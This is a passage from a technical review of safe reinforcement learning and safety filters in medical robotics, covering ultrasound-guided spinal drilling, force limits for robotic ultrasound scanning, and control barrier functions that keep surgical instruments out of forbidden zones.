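In a later version of the filter, the drill stays where it is when the filter rejects an action, whereas a control barrier function would slow the drill as it approached the unsafe region. Staying still is sensible in solid bone, although it may leave the hole unfinished. It is less helpful if the drill is already in the wrong place or if breathing moves the vertebra.

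In this example, with σ at 0.4 mm, the filter accepts a step only if the predicted clearance is at least 1.8 mm, so the "guarantee" covers only overestimates of up to 1.8 mm. If the network predicts 2 mm but overestimates by 2.5 mm, the filter accepts the step and the drill ends up 0.5 mm inside the forbidden tissue.

A larger σ would have prevented this, but σ is also an estimate. In an unusual vertebra, the network could predict the wrong distance and still output a small σ. The filter therefore guarantees safety only if the network's errors never exceed the filter's margin, and nothing in the network's training ensures this for a new patient.

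### Safe paths in familiar and new patients

The researchers first tested the planner with simulated ultrasound on five digital models of human bodies made from MRI scans. They trained a separate policy for each model, so each policy was tested on anatomy it had trained on, but with new scan errors. They generated 200 paths per model and counted a path as unsafe if it damaged critical anatomy, broke through the vertebra or went too far into the soft tissue at the side.

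Depending on the model, 98–100% of the paths were safe, and the drill reached more than 90% of the reference depth on average. A safety rate of 98% means four unsafe paths in 200. Even with none in 200, the true rate of unsafe paths could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

*SafeRPlan* reports that the filter made more paths safe but reduced drilling depth. The full system was also safer than planners that rely on registration, though its paths deviated more from the reference. The deviation may be acceptable, because some pedicles are narrow in one direction and wide in the other, and so allow several suitable paths.

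The researchers then planned paths on real ultrasound scans of volunteers and checked the paths against CT images, without drilling into anyone. One group of volunteers contributed scans for both training and testing, and a second group only for testing. All three versions of the planner in the table use the filter.

| Training of the policy | Safe paths, first group | Safe paths, new group |
|---|---|---|
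| Without corrupted scans or a teacher | 92% | 71% |
| With corrupted scans | 96% | 92% |
| With corrupted scans and a teacher | 99% | 88% |

The version that performed best on familiar patients did not perform best on new ones. The difference between 92% and 88% could be due to chance, but the simplest version's drop from 92% to 71% is probably too large to be. Corrupting the training scans seems to have helped most with new patients.

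These results may overstate performance when the view is incomplete, because the researchers included only vertebrae whose surface the ultrasound had captured well enough. This excluded the worst scans, which would have given the filter the least information.

Hospitals could avoid the problem of new anatomy by training a policy on each patient's own scans before the operation, as the researchers did with the digital models. Training would take 10 to 15 hours, which seems feasible for planned surgery. Someone would still need to check each new policy, because a test of one patient's policy is weak evidence about the next patient's.

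### Why the filter helps least where it is needed most

*SonoGym* (Ao, Moghani and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from the same group, separates the effect of the filter from that of the policy. Its simulator generates ultrasound images either from a physical model of sound or with a neural network trained on real scans. The policy steers the drill through a narrow, 50-mm-long corridor from the skin to a target in a lumbar vertebra.

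For this task, they modified the filter to predict a cost instead of a distance. The cost is 1 if the drill is outside the safe region and 0 otherwise. The drill stays still if the predicted cost is too close to a set limit. This limit applies to each step, whereas the budget in the colon study applied to the total for an episode.

The safe ratio in the table is the share of drill positions, across 100 trials, that lay in the safe region. The last column is calculated from the first two.

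| Test | Safe ratio without filter | Safe ratio with filter | Unsafe positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patient, familiar physics-based images | 99.9% | 100.0% | Nearly all |
| Familiar patient, familiar network-generated images | 93.1% | 95.3% | 32% |
| Familiar patient, images from a new network | 93.1% | 96.0% | 42% |
| New patient, physics-based images | 88.3% | 89.8% | 13% |
| New patient, network-generated images | 52.9% | 60.1% | 15% |

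The filter removed about a third or more of the unsafe positions with a familiar patient, but only about a seventh with a new patient, where there were more to remove. This is probably because the filter learned from the same few patients as the policy, so an anatomy that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the other. Each comparison with a new patient covers a single person, so the percentages could be quite different for others.

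The drill also ended farther from the target depth with the filter. In the new patient with physics-based images, the average distance was 27.3 mm with the filter and 20.5 mm without it. Part of the gain in safety evidently comes from drilling less.

The safe ratio is calculated over positions rather than operations, so it doesn't show how many patients would be injured. If each trial lasts the full 600 steps, 100 trials contain 60,000 positions, and a ratio of 99.9% means about 60 of them are unsafe. Those could all come from one trial or from 60 different trials. The 100.0% is also rounded, so it could include nearly 30 unsafe positions.

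Ao and colleagues also tried Lagrangian training, the method from the colon study, but none of the settings they tested produced a consistently successful policy. In the new patient with network-generated images, a policy trained by imitation had a safe ratio of 72.1%, higher than reinforcement learning with the filter, but imitation was less safe in every other test in the table. The simulated patients do not breathe and their tissue does not deform.

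### Replacing the word "guarantee" with stated assumptions

The journal version changed "guarantee" to "ensure", which is about as strong a claim. The group was more cautious in another 2025 paper, *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* (Ao, Prajapat and colleagues), which says that deep reinforcement learning approaches "often lack explainability and safety guarantees". The paper cites the group's own planner as an example of safer performance in simulation, but uses a different method to obtain a guarantee.

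Model predictive control uses a model of the robot to calculate several movements ahead, carries out the first and then calculates again. In the new system, a neural network still finds the bone in the ultrasound images, but the controller relies on explicit assumptions about the network's error. One part is assumed to be a bias that stays within a fixed bound. The other is assumed to be random, with large errors becoming rare at least as quickly as in a bell curve.

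The controller uses these assumptions to calculate a region that should contain the drill with at least 99% probability, and it plans movements that keep the whole region inside the safe zone. The researchers proved that the controller can do this at every step if the assumptions hold and a valid plan exists at the start.

The proof allows a 1% risk of violation at each step, so it does not establish a hard constraint. If the risks were independent, 100 steps would give a 63% chance of at least one violation. The error bounds also come from 100 simulated drillings, so the proof applies to a real patient only as far as the simulation is accurate.

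The tests illustrate how much depends on these assumptions. All the predictive controllers in the table aimed for 99%.

| Assumption about errors | Lowest share of runs inside the predicted region at any step | Rate of breaking through the vertebra |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded bias plus random error | 100% | 0% |
| Random error without bias | 84% | 0.11% |
| Bell-shaped random error | 23% | 4.39% |
| None (simple position control) | Not applicable | 6.47% |

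With the wrong assumption, a promised 99% fell to 23% at the worst moment. The controller with the best assumptions never broke through the bone or breached the side of the pedicle by more than 2 mm, while simple position control exceeded 2 mm in about 12% of cases. The definition of a case is unclear, because a rate such as 0.11% cannot be a share of the 100 test runs.

Ao and colleagues also tested a controller that assumes all errors are strictly bounded and plans for the worst combination. Of these methods, it is the closest to a hard constraint. It found no path to the target because the region where the drill might be was too large to fit through the bone. Better measurements would shrink this region. Without them, the only options are not to drill or to accept some risk.

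### Tests on physical bone

*SafeRPlan* also planned paths from ultrasound scans of a physical spine model in water, again without drilling them. The model had no soft tissue, so the test could not measure damage to nerves or vessels.

*Ultrasound-Based Robot-Assisted Drilling for Minimally Invasive Pedicle Screw Placement* reports physical drilling that followed a preplanned path rather than a learned policy. The robot drilled 16 times in a human cadaver spine under ultrasound guidance. It missed the planned entry point by an average of 3.1 mm and the planned stopping point by 4.1 mm, with a reported success rate of 87.5%. Errors this large are a serious problem for any planner that allows a breach of only 2 mm.

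A sensor in the drill can catch some of these errors because it does not depend on the scan. Perez Velasquez and colleagues used a drill bit with electrodes in its tip to measure how well the surrounding tissue conducts electricity. Dense outer bone conducts poorly, spongy inner bone conducts better, and blood and soft tissue conduct best. As the drill starts to crack the wall of the spinal canal, fluid reaches the tip and the measured conductivity rises sharply.

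The software measures a baseline early in the drilling. It stops the drill if the reading exceeds a threshold of 2.4 times the baseline, kept within fixed upper and lower limits, or rises by more than 230 millivolts over the last 2 mm. Unlike the learned filter, this check doesn't need to predict where the canal is.

Perez Velasquez and colleagues, three of whom work for the sensor's manufacturer, aimed the drill towards the spinal canal in 51 pig vertebrae. The drill stopped before perforating the canal every time. They measured deformation of the canal wall, of up to 1.4 mm, in 45 of the drillings, which counted as grade B. Even with no perforations in 51 attempts, the true perforation rate could still be more than 5%.

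The researchers excluded drillings that strayed too far from the intended path. Every remaining path led towards the spinal canal, so the experiment could not measure how often the sensor would stop a correctly aimed drill.

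## Scanning a person with a robotic ultrasound probe

An ultrasound robot has to press on the patient throughout the scan, because a probe that loses contact with the skin produces no usable image. A policy for an endoscope or guidewire can usually minimise contact, but an ultrasound policy has to keep the contact force between a lower and an upper limit.

*Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to choose this force when scanning the spine for scoliosis, a sideways curvature. In such a scan, the operator slides the probe up the back from the waist to the neck, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional picture. The researchers trained the policy on a physical robot that pressed on a phantom of the upper body, so any violations during training were physical rather than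 simulated. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes exceeded their limit of 10 N and that their constrained version did not.

### Why the force needs two limits

*A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* explains that when the probe presses too lightly, sound passes poorly between it and the skin, which spoils the image. Image quality improves with force up to a point and then levels off, and pressing harder after that may hurt or injure the patient.

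The designers of *EmbodiedUS-FS* (2026), a system for ultrasound robots, write the constraint as a range:

*f*min(*k*) ≤ *f* ≤ *f*max(*k*)

Here *f* is the contact force and *k* is the current stage of the scan, so the limits can change between stages. When the system's safety filter detects danger or persistent uncertainty, it prompts medical staff to confirm the action or take over.

The force depends on the patient's body as well as on the robot. It is roughly the stiffness of the tissue multiplied by how far the probe sinks in. The phantom that Duan and colleagues used has a mean stiffness of 195 N per metre. A gelatin phantom in another experiment, by Foster, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Rate Force-Image Control with Model-Based Orientation Limits for Robotic Ultrasound*, had a stiffness of about 1,133 N per metre. Suppose that a breath raises the patient's back by 5 mm against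 a probe that stays where it is. The force would rise by:

195 × 0.005 ≈ 1.0 N on the softer surface

1,133 × 0.005 ≈ 5.7 N on the stiffer one

A force controller would move the probe back and cancel part of the increase, but only once the force had begun to rise.

Body shape also affects how much force a good image requires. *Ultrasound-Guided Assistive Robots for Scoliosis Assessment with Optimization-based Control and Variable Impedance* (Duan, Victorova and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from the same group that did not use reinforcement learning, bases the target force on the person's body mass index. A force that gives a clear image of a thin patient's spine may be too low for a patient with more fat over the bone.

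### Learning how hard to press

The policy in the 2025 study receives the current ultrasound image and outputs a force. A separate controller moves the probe to maintain that force, and another keeps the probe perpendicular to the back.

The researchers trained the policy at six points, three on the lower back and three higher up, next to the ribs. In each round of training, the robot made five runs and the software then updated the policy. Each point took up to 100 rounds, or 500 runs, for a total of up to 3,000 runs. Training started from a constant force of 0.5 N.

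Sonographers often disagree about the quality of a spinal image, so Duan and colleagues scored the policy on a substitute for image quality. They used a neural network's confidence score for detecting the spinous process, the bony bump at the back of each vertebra. The policy learns to increase this score.

Before training, the researchers pressed the probe against one point on the lower back and one higher up, with constant forces of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 N. The images became clearer and the network's confidence rose as the force increased. The score includes no penalty for force, so it rewards a policy for pressing harder as long as confidence rises. It doesn't reward reducing the force once confidence levels off, so the constraint is the only part of training that favours a gentler scan.

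### What happens near the limit

The training problem is formulated as a constrained Markov decision process, as in the colon study, but the software enforces the constraint differently. The colon study used Lagrangian training, which *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* describes as a remedy applied after a violation. This delay can make training overshoot the limit and oscillate around it.

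Duan and colleagues instead used a logarithmic barrier, which adds a penalty before the policy reaches the limit:

penalty = −μ log(*s*)

Here *s* is the gap between the budget and the new policy's estimated cost, and μ is a small positive number. As *s* approaches zero, the penalty grows without bound, and it pushes the policy away from the limit with strength μ/*s*. In the example below, the cost is the average force in a run, the budget is 10 N and μ is 0.1.

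| Estimated average force | Remaining gap, *s* | Push away from the limit, μ/*s* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 5 N | 0.02 |
| 9 N | 1 N | 0.1 |
| 9.9 N | 0.1 N | 1 |
| 9.99 N | 0.01 N | 10 |

At 5 N the barrier has little effect, so the policy can increase the force to improve the image. Close to 10 N, the barrier's push toward lower force outweighs any plausible gain in image quality. The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so the policy has to start below the limit, and the initial force of 0.5 N ensures that it does.

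This logarithmic barrier acts on policy updates between rounds, whereas a control barrier function acts on the robot's movements. If the probe starts to press too hard during a run, the logarithmic barrier has no effect until the run ends.

Duan and colleagues write that the policy respects "the hard constraints by expectation". The constraints are therefore soft, because they apply to the average over many runs and a single run can still exceed the limit. The software also estimates that average from only five runs, and it predicts the effect of an update with a linear approximation that is accurate only for small changes.

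The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the policy's image score improves with every update and the scores of successive policies cannot differ by more than a certain amount. Neither proof shows that the force stays below 10 N.

### Imitation with and without demonstrations

Duan and colleagues say that imitation guides the size of their updates, meaning that each new policy "imitates" the previous one. The software measures how much the two policies' choices of force differ, on average, and takes the largest step that keeps the estimated difference within a set bound. Small steps make training more stable and help keep the straight-line approximation accurate. Nobody demonstrated a scan for the policy to copy, so this imitation doesn't teach it how a sonographer would treat a patient.

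Duan and colleagues' 2022 study used human demonstrations. A medical expert guided the robot arm along a phantom's back five times, and the software measured how much the five paths varied at each point. The robot then held its course stiffly where the paths were close together and yielded more easily where they diverged. The group expected the paths to agree over thick fat, where a firm push improves the image, and to vary over bony areas, where a compliant arm is less likely to hurt the patient.

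The demonstrations therefore determined how firmly the arm resisted being pushed off course, but the researchers set the contact force. The expert also demonstrated on a phantom, so the recordings contain no patient reactions, such as flinching or complaining.

### Violations during training and afterwards

Duan and colleagues plot the force at each of the six points over the rounds of training. They write that ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded 10 N "in some cases" and that the constrained version stayed within the limit. They do not report how many runs had a violation, so the episode violation rate is unknown for both methods. Each round contains five runs, so a curve with one value per round may not show the highest force in any of them.

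The result shows that ordinary trial and error can push a real probe past a limit the researchers considered necessary. It is weaker evidence that the constrained method would keep people safe, because it comes from one phantom and the method limits only an average.

A simpler safeguard, capping the commanded force, might have worked at least as well. The policy outputs a force, so software could reduce any command above 10 N to 10 N, both during and after training. The abdominal scanner in *Visuotactile and Explicitly Force-Controlled Robotic Ultrasound for Abdominal Volumetric Reconstruction* (2026) caps its force commands for the patient's safety and comfort. The controller in the 2022 study also includes bounds on contact force in its calculation at every control step. Duan and colleagues compared their method only with unconstrained learning, so their results don't show what constrained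 training adds to a cap.

A cap on the commanded force needs a margin, because the actual force differs from it. In the 2022 study, the difference stayed below 1 N on a phantom. If the difference were always that small, a cap of 9 N would keep the actual force below 10 N.

After training, the researchers fitted a smooth force profile to the values learned at the six points and used it to scan the phantom's whole back. They did this for both methods and judged the two spinal images to be of comparable quality and good enough for assessing scoliosis, so the constraint did not obviously reduce image quality. However, the researchers compared the images by eye, without ratings from independent sonographers, and did not report how many violations occurred during these scans.

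### Where 0.5–5 N and 10 N apply

The review by Shahid and colleagues reports that this study evaluated forces of 0.5–5 N and imposed a maximum of 10 N. Both figures are in the paper. The 0.5–5 N range comes from the comparison of constant forces before training and was neither a safe range nor a limit on the policy. The 10 N maximum applied during training, and the researchers cite no measurement of pain or injury to support it.

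The group's earlier work confirms that 10 N is not an injury threshold. In 2022, Duan and colleagues used 10 N, the maximum force in the later study, as the normal working force on a human volunteer. They also used 7 N and 15 N on a phantom, where the higher force gave the clearer image.

Neither figure applies to other procedures, partly because the effect of a force depends on the area it acts on. The probe in the 2022 study has a face of 80 by 15 mm, so 10 N spread evenly over it is about 0.008 N per mm². The same force on an instrument tip with a contact area of 1 mm² would be 10 N per mm², 1,200 times as much. A force of 10 N is also more than six times the force at which the King's College London group estimates that a brain artery would rupture. Even for ultrasound, a limit for the back muscles could be far too high for the neck, where the thyroid scanner described earlier kept to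 2–4 N.

### Contact with living people

The 2025 study involved no human participants, only a phantom, which does not breathe, tense its muscles or move away. Duan and colleagues hope to relate the best force to body mass index, skin elasticity and muscle distribution. This would be necessary because nobody could repeat thousands of training runs on each patient.

Foster and colleagues tested the same controllers on a gelatin phantom and on the back of one volunteer's knee. Their robot does not use a learned policy, but it faces the same physical problem as robots that do. Turning the probe to improve the image also changes how hard it presses, and the force can rise before the next image arrives. The researchers derived a limit on how fast the probe may turn.

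The limit mattered more on the volunteer than on the phantom. Without it, the typical force error over a scan was higher by 0.40 N on the phantom and 1.05 N on the volunteer, and the peak error in the first second was higher by 2.3 N and 5.9 N, respectively. Foster and colleagues point out that living tissue varies in stiffness and curvature, and that the pulse, muscle activity and small leg movements disturb the contact. One edge of the probe also lost contact with the skin for long periods, and the image signal that should have corrected the probe's angle was mostly noise.

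Some attempts to position the probe on the volunteer ended in an emergency stop, which the robot triggers when the estimated force exceeds 30 N. This often happened when the probe reached its maximum tilt and the software abruptly halted the rotation, so enforcing the hard limit on tilt contributed to violations of the hard limit on force. Foster and colleagues left these attempts out of their analysis, although these attempts may be the most informative for safety.

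The largest of these tests on people used imitation learning. In *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound*, Bi, Han and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train a policy by trial and error on patients and note that simulated ultrasound is not realistic enough to use instead. They trained their policies on 294 scans performed by hand and tested them on 16 people who had not contributed to the training data. The policy receives the contact force as an input, the software limits how far each command can move or turn the probe, and the participant holds an emergency stop button. These measures make high forces less likely but do not impose a hard constraint on force.

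The researchers compared their method with π0, a general-purpose robot model that they trained further on the same scans. They ran each method 50 times on each task.

| Task | Success, new method | Success, π0 | Mean peak force, new method | Mean peak force, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 96% | 86% | 4.3 N | 7.2 N |
| Gallbladder | 94% | 52% | 3.3 N | 4.4 N |
| Liver | 88% | 58% | 3.8 N | 4.7 N |
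| Artery in the forearm | 94% | 70% | 4.4 N | 2.9 N |

Six physicians rated the abdominal images without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the new method averaged 3.5 to 4.0 and π0 averaged 2.2 to 2.8, so the method that used less force also produced better images. In the forearm, π0 pressed more gently but showed the artery clearly in only 66% of the images, compared with 99.6% for the new method. Insufficient contact may explain part of that difference, though π0 may also have steered the probe less accurately.

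Some pushes were much harder than the averages suggest. In π0's kidney scans, the peak forces had a mean of 7.2 N and a standard deviation of 8.3 N. Because forces cannot be negative, a spread this wide means at least one successful scan peaked above 16 N. The new method's standard deviations were at most 2.0 N, which suggests more consistent contact but does not show the highest force.

The force figures also cover only successful attempts, so they leave out 14 of the new method's 200 attempts and 67 of π0's. The probe may well press too hard in a scan that fails. Bi and colleagues had volunteers hold their breath while an operator recorded the liver and gallbladder scans, so the policies for these organs were trained on scans of unusually still bodies.

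A force sensor also cannot measure comfort. *UltraDP* (2025), which describes a learned system for scanning the carotid artery in the neck, collected 24 questionnaires in which volunteers rated the system's comfort favourably compared with two other methods. Such ratings can identify scans that are unpleasant even when the force stays within its limit, but a few dozen comfortable scans provide little evidence about rare, dangerous pushes.

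## Keeping surgical instruments out of forbidden zones

Many operations take place close to a vessel, nerve or organ that the instrument must never touch. Software can represent this structure as a forbidden zone with a known position and shape. Two studies from 2026 tested methods for keeping instruments out of such zones. One added a safety filter to policies that were already trained and tested it on a physical da Vinci robot. The other built the zone into the training of a policy that shares control of an instrument with a surgeon.

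An older tool for this is the virtual fixture, a boundary or path that exists only in software. A guidance fixture keeps the instrument on a planned path, and a forbidden-region fixture keeps it out of a marked area. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, point out that virtual fixtures come without a formal guarantee, and that the restriction usually changes abruptly at the boundary, which can cause unintended movements that damage tissue. The ultrasound robot that exceeded its force limit after an abrupt halt at its maximum tilt had a similar problem. A control barrier function avoids the abrupt change by slowing the instrument before it reaches the boundary.

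### How a control barrier function limits speed

A control barrier function assigns a number, *h*, to every state of the robot. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative inside the forbidden zone. In the simplest case, *h* is the distance from the instrument's tip to the vessel wall. The filter allows an action only if:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive number that the developers choose. The rate of change is negative when the tip approaches the vessel, so the condition limits the speed of approach to α times the remaining distance. It doesn't restrict movement away from the vessel or alongside it.

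Suppose α is 1 per second. The tip may then approach the vessel at up to 2 mm/s when it is 2 mm away, and at up to 0.5 mm/s when it is 0.5 mm away. If it started 2 mm away and always approached at the highest permitted speed, it would be 0.74 mm away after one second, 0.27 mm after two and 0.10 mm after three, and it would never reach the vessel.

When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter searches for the allowed action nearest to it:

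minimise ‖*a* − *a*policy‖² subject to the condition on *h*

Here *a*policy is the action the policy proposes and *a* is the action the robot carries out. For most robots, the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can solve the problem within milliseconds. The table is for a policy that always proposes moving at 3 mm/s towards the vessel and 4 mm/s alongside it.

| Distance to the vessel | Highest approach speed | Action after filtering |
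|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4 mm/s | 3 mm/s towards, 4 mm/s alongside (unchanged) |
| 2 mm | 2 mm/s | 2 mm/s towards, 4 mm/s alongside |
| 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm/s | 0.5 mm/s towards, 4 mm/s alongside |
| 0 mm | 0 mm/s | 4 mm/s alongside |

The instrument slides past the vessel instead of stopping, unlike the spinal drill, which stayed still whenever its distance-based filter rejected a step.

A larger α lets the instrument work faster and closer to the vessel but leaves less time to correct mistakes. With α at 20 per second, a tip 0.5 mm from the vessel may approach at 10 mm/s. If the filter checks the position ten times a second, the tip can travel 1 mm before the next check and end up 0.5 mm inside the vessel. Kim and colleagues warn that too large an α can break the guarantee. Their method also requires the robot's speed controller to correct errors at a rate faster than α.

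*h* changes when either the vessel or the tip moves. If a breath pushes the vessel towards the tip at 1 mm/s when they are 0.5 mm apart, the tip has to retreat at 0.5 mm/s or more to satisfy the condition. The filter can command this only if it has data on the vessel's motion.

The guarantee also depends on where the developers draw the zone. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) requires that the set of states the filter treats as safe exclude every failure state. If the software places the vessel wall 1 mm too far away, the instrument could enter the wall even if the filter enforces that boundary perfectly.

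### What an error in the motion model does

To apply the condition, the filter has to predict how an action will change *h*, and for that it needs a model of how the robot moves. Suppose that the model underestimates the approach speed by 1 mm/s. At 2 mm from the vessel, the filter permits a predicted speed of 2 mm/s, but the tip actually approaches at 3 mm/s. With α still at 1 per second, the distance now changes according to:

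rate of change of *h* = −*h* − 1

If the policy keeps pushing towards the vessel, the tip reaches the wall after 1.1 seconds, still moving at 1 mm/s. Once the tip is inside, *h* is negative and the filter commands a retreat, but the error also cancels part of that retreat, and the tip eventually settles 1 mm inside the vessel.

The usual remedy is to subtract the largest expected error from the permitted speed. With an allowance of 1 mm/s, the filter permits a predicted approach speed of 1 mm/s at a distance of 2 mm and zero at 1 mm. The tip then stays outside the vessel as long as the error is no more than 1 mm/s. However, if the model is accurate, the tip stops 1 mm from the vessel and cannot reach a closer target. If the true error is 1.5 mm/s, the tip can still end up 0.5 mm inside the vessel.

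A "robust" guarantee can still allow a tool to enter a forbidden zone. To account for disturbances such as the force of cutting, Kim and colleagues guarantee only that the tool stays within a slightly enlarged safe region, which overlaps the forbidden zone. This limits how far the tool can intrude. A developer who wants a hard constraint would have to move the forbidden zone's boundary outwards by at least the width of the overlap.

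### The SSP filter and its learned model

In *SSP* ("Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy"), Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that works with any surgical policy. They trained a small neural network on 100 simulated demonstrations of each task to predict how quickly the instrument's position and orientation change in response to a command, because surgical robots are difficult to model by hand.

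The filter enforces two constraints. The spatial constraint keeps the tip out of a forbidden zone, which is either a sphere or a cylinder. The behavioural constraint keeps the robot close to states in the demonstrations, because the learned model may be unreliable elsewhere.

To allow for errors in the model, the researchers measure the largest difference between the predicted and actual motion and subtract its effect from the permitted approach speed. They also require the condition to hold at every position the tip could be in, given the largest measured position error. They then prove that a robot starting in a safe state stays safe.

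The proof assumes that the real error never exceeds the largest error measured so far. The behavioural constraint is meant to ensure this, but staying near a demonstration doesn't mathematically limit the error. The constraint is also very loose, since it only requires the state to stay within 0.5 of the nearest demonstrated state. If positions are in metres, like the path lengths in the study, the instrument could stray half a metre from every demonstration, which is more than the length of the straight test path (0.35 m). The proof also needs at least one action that satisfies both constraints.

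### Collisions and success with the SSP filter

Hu and colleagues tested the filter in SurRoL, the simulator that CUHK's team also used, on four tasks: moving to a needle, picking up a needle, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. DEX, the policy in the table, used demonstrations to guide its exploration during reinforcement learning. Each number in the table covers 60 runs. A safe success is a run that completes the task without touching the zone.

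| Task | Zone | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Safe success without filter | Safe success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle | Cylinder | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Reach needle | Sphere | 70% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Pick up needle | Cylinder | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up needle | Sphere | 98% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Retrieve gauze | Cylinder | 72% | 0% | 12% | 68% |
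| Retrieve gauze | Sphere | 50% | 0% | 40% | 82% |
| Transfer block | Cylinder | 57% | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Transfer block | Sphere | 58% | 0% | 27% | 55% |

The filter eliminated all collisions in these 480 runs, which is much better than the learned drilling filter did with new patients. The high collision rates without the filter are less surprising given that the researchers placed the zones in the robot's way and the policy takes no account of them.

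The policy did worst on block transfer. With the filter and a spherical zone, it completed 55% of runs, and none of the runs had a collision. Without the filter, its success rate was only 73%, even ignoring collisions. The filter lowered the success rate more when the task was picking up a needle past a sphere, from 94% to 62%.

A filter corrects one action at a time and has no plan for finishing the task. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) lists deadlock among the known drawbacks of such filters. For example, a policy may keep trying to move straight towards a needle behind the zone while the filter keeps blocking the movement. Hu and colleagues also tested a policy trained by imitation, and its success at picking up the needle fell from 99% to 12% with the filter on. It collided in no more than 5% of those runs,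 so in most of them it avoided a collision but failed to pick up the needle. A likely reason is that the filter diverted the robot to positions where no demonstration had shown how to continue.

### Why near-zero is not zero

Hu and colleagues describe the collision rate as "near zero" when the filter is on. The reinforcement learning policy had no collisions, but the imitation policy still collided in seven of its eight combinations of task and zone, in up to 18% of runs. A conventional path-following controller, also filtered, collided in two of eight, in up to 17% of runs. The theorem covers all three controllers, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in the runs with collisions.

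The error allowance is one candidate, because an allowance based on ordinary runs could be too small when the filter intervenes. The filter pushes the robot away from its usual path and into states where the motion model is less accurate. In six of the eight combinations for the reinforcement learning policy, the largest error in predicted motion was higher with the filter than without it. For reaching the needle past a cylinder, it was four times as high.

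The way the cylinder is modeled may be another cause of collisions. Every filtered controller that collided on a task did so more often with the cylinder than with the sphere. A point is outside a cylinder if it is beyond the side or beyond either end, so the researchers calculate one value for each and combine them with a smoothed maximum. Some smoothing formulas give a result slightly above the true maximum, which would make a thin layer just inside the cylinder's surface count as safe.

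The researchers also cite the positive average safety margin as evidence that the robot strictly stays within the boundary. This margin is the lowest value of the barrier function in each run, averaged over all runs, so runs that stay well clear of the boundary can offset runs that cross it. Without the filter, the reinforcement learning policy had a positive average margin when reaching for the needle past a cylinder, even though half of the runs had a collision.

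Zero collisions in 60 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of almost 5% for that task and zone. The count also covers only the tip of the instrument, not the shaft behind it.

### Tests on the da Vinci Research Kit

Hu and colleagues transferred the policy and the motion model, unchanged, to the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot. The robot had to pick up a needle or a piece of gauze with a forbidden zone in the way, either a sphere of 40 mm radius or a cylinder of 34 mm radius. Over ten trials, the reinforcement learning policy entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it.

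This is strong evidence that the filter works on physical hardware, since so large a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because a filter that fails in a quarter of trials would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. The zones were also fixed shapes, and the researchers gave the software their positions. They plan to detect zones with a camera, which would add vision errors to those of the motion model.

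In another experiment, the robot cut along a planned path on a model of a lung with a spherical forbidden zone around a simulated vessel. It followed the path into the zone without the filter, but went around the zone and rejoined the path with the filter on. The controller followed a path that people had defined rather than a learned policy. In a suturing demonstration, a reinforcement learning policy grasped the needle, and a controller that also followed a path defined by people then drove it through a training board.

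### Filters for suturing and endoscopic cutting

Two 2025 studies applied barrier functions to other surgical tasks, but neither used reinforcement learning or tested its filter on a physical robot. They are more useful for the practical problems they identify.

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained policies to insert a needle by imitating about 100 simulated insertions. Once a stitch has started, their barrier function keeps the needle's tip inside an ellipsoid around the wound, rather than outside a forbidden zone, so that the robot cannot pull the needle out sideways and tear the tissue.

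The simulator's control loop could not run faster than once a second, so the researchers recorded a run and then applied the filter to the recording. The filter kept the recorded path inside the ellipsoid. The da Vinci Research Kit accepts at least 100 commands a second, so speed should be less of a problem there. But cables move its instruments, and the sensors are at the motors rather than at the tip. Because of slack in the cables, the tip may not be where the software calculates it to be, and tissue can add to the error by bending the instrument.

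The filter also cannot detect when the task itself has gone wrong. To catch such failures, Empleo and colleagues trained several copies of the policy and measured how much their proposed actions differed. Strong disagreement suggests a situation unlike the training data, and the system is then meant to return control to the surgeon. In one test, the robot dropped the needle at step 8 and the software detected the problem at step 30. A barrier function would not have detected it, because the tip was still in a permitted position.

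Kim and colleagues studied endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which a doctor cuts around an early tumour in the digestive tract and removes it in one piece. The tumour is a forbidden zone because cutting into it would spoil the later examination of the tissue. Tumours can be close together, so the filter applies one condition for each.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on planned cutting paths, not on a learned policy. The paths ran through marked points, some of which the researchers deliberately placed inside the forbidden zones. In all three simulated scenarios, the filter led the tool around the zones. The simulation used an accurate model of the robot and known tumour positions, and it left out forces between the tool and the tissue. On a real cable-driven endoscope, the researchers expect to need a separate model of the lag between the motors and the tip, because their method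 depends on measuring the tip's speed accurately.

### Why a budget of zero destabilises training

The alternative to a filter is to make avoidance part of what the policy learns. The obvious tool is Lagrangian training, which the colon study used with a budget of 500. A forbidden zone calls for a budget of zero, and the update then becomes:

λ ← λ + η*C*

As before, λ is the multiplier, *C* the average cost and η a small step size. The cost is never negative, so λ never falls. If η is 0.001 and the average cost is 100, λ rises by 0.1 with every update. When the policy improves and the cost drops to 1, λ still rises by 0.001 per update. It stops growing only if violations disappear completely, which is unlikely while the policy is still trying new actions.

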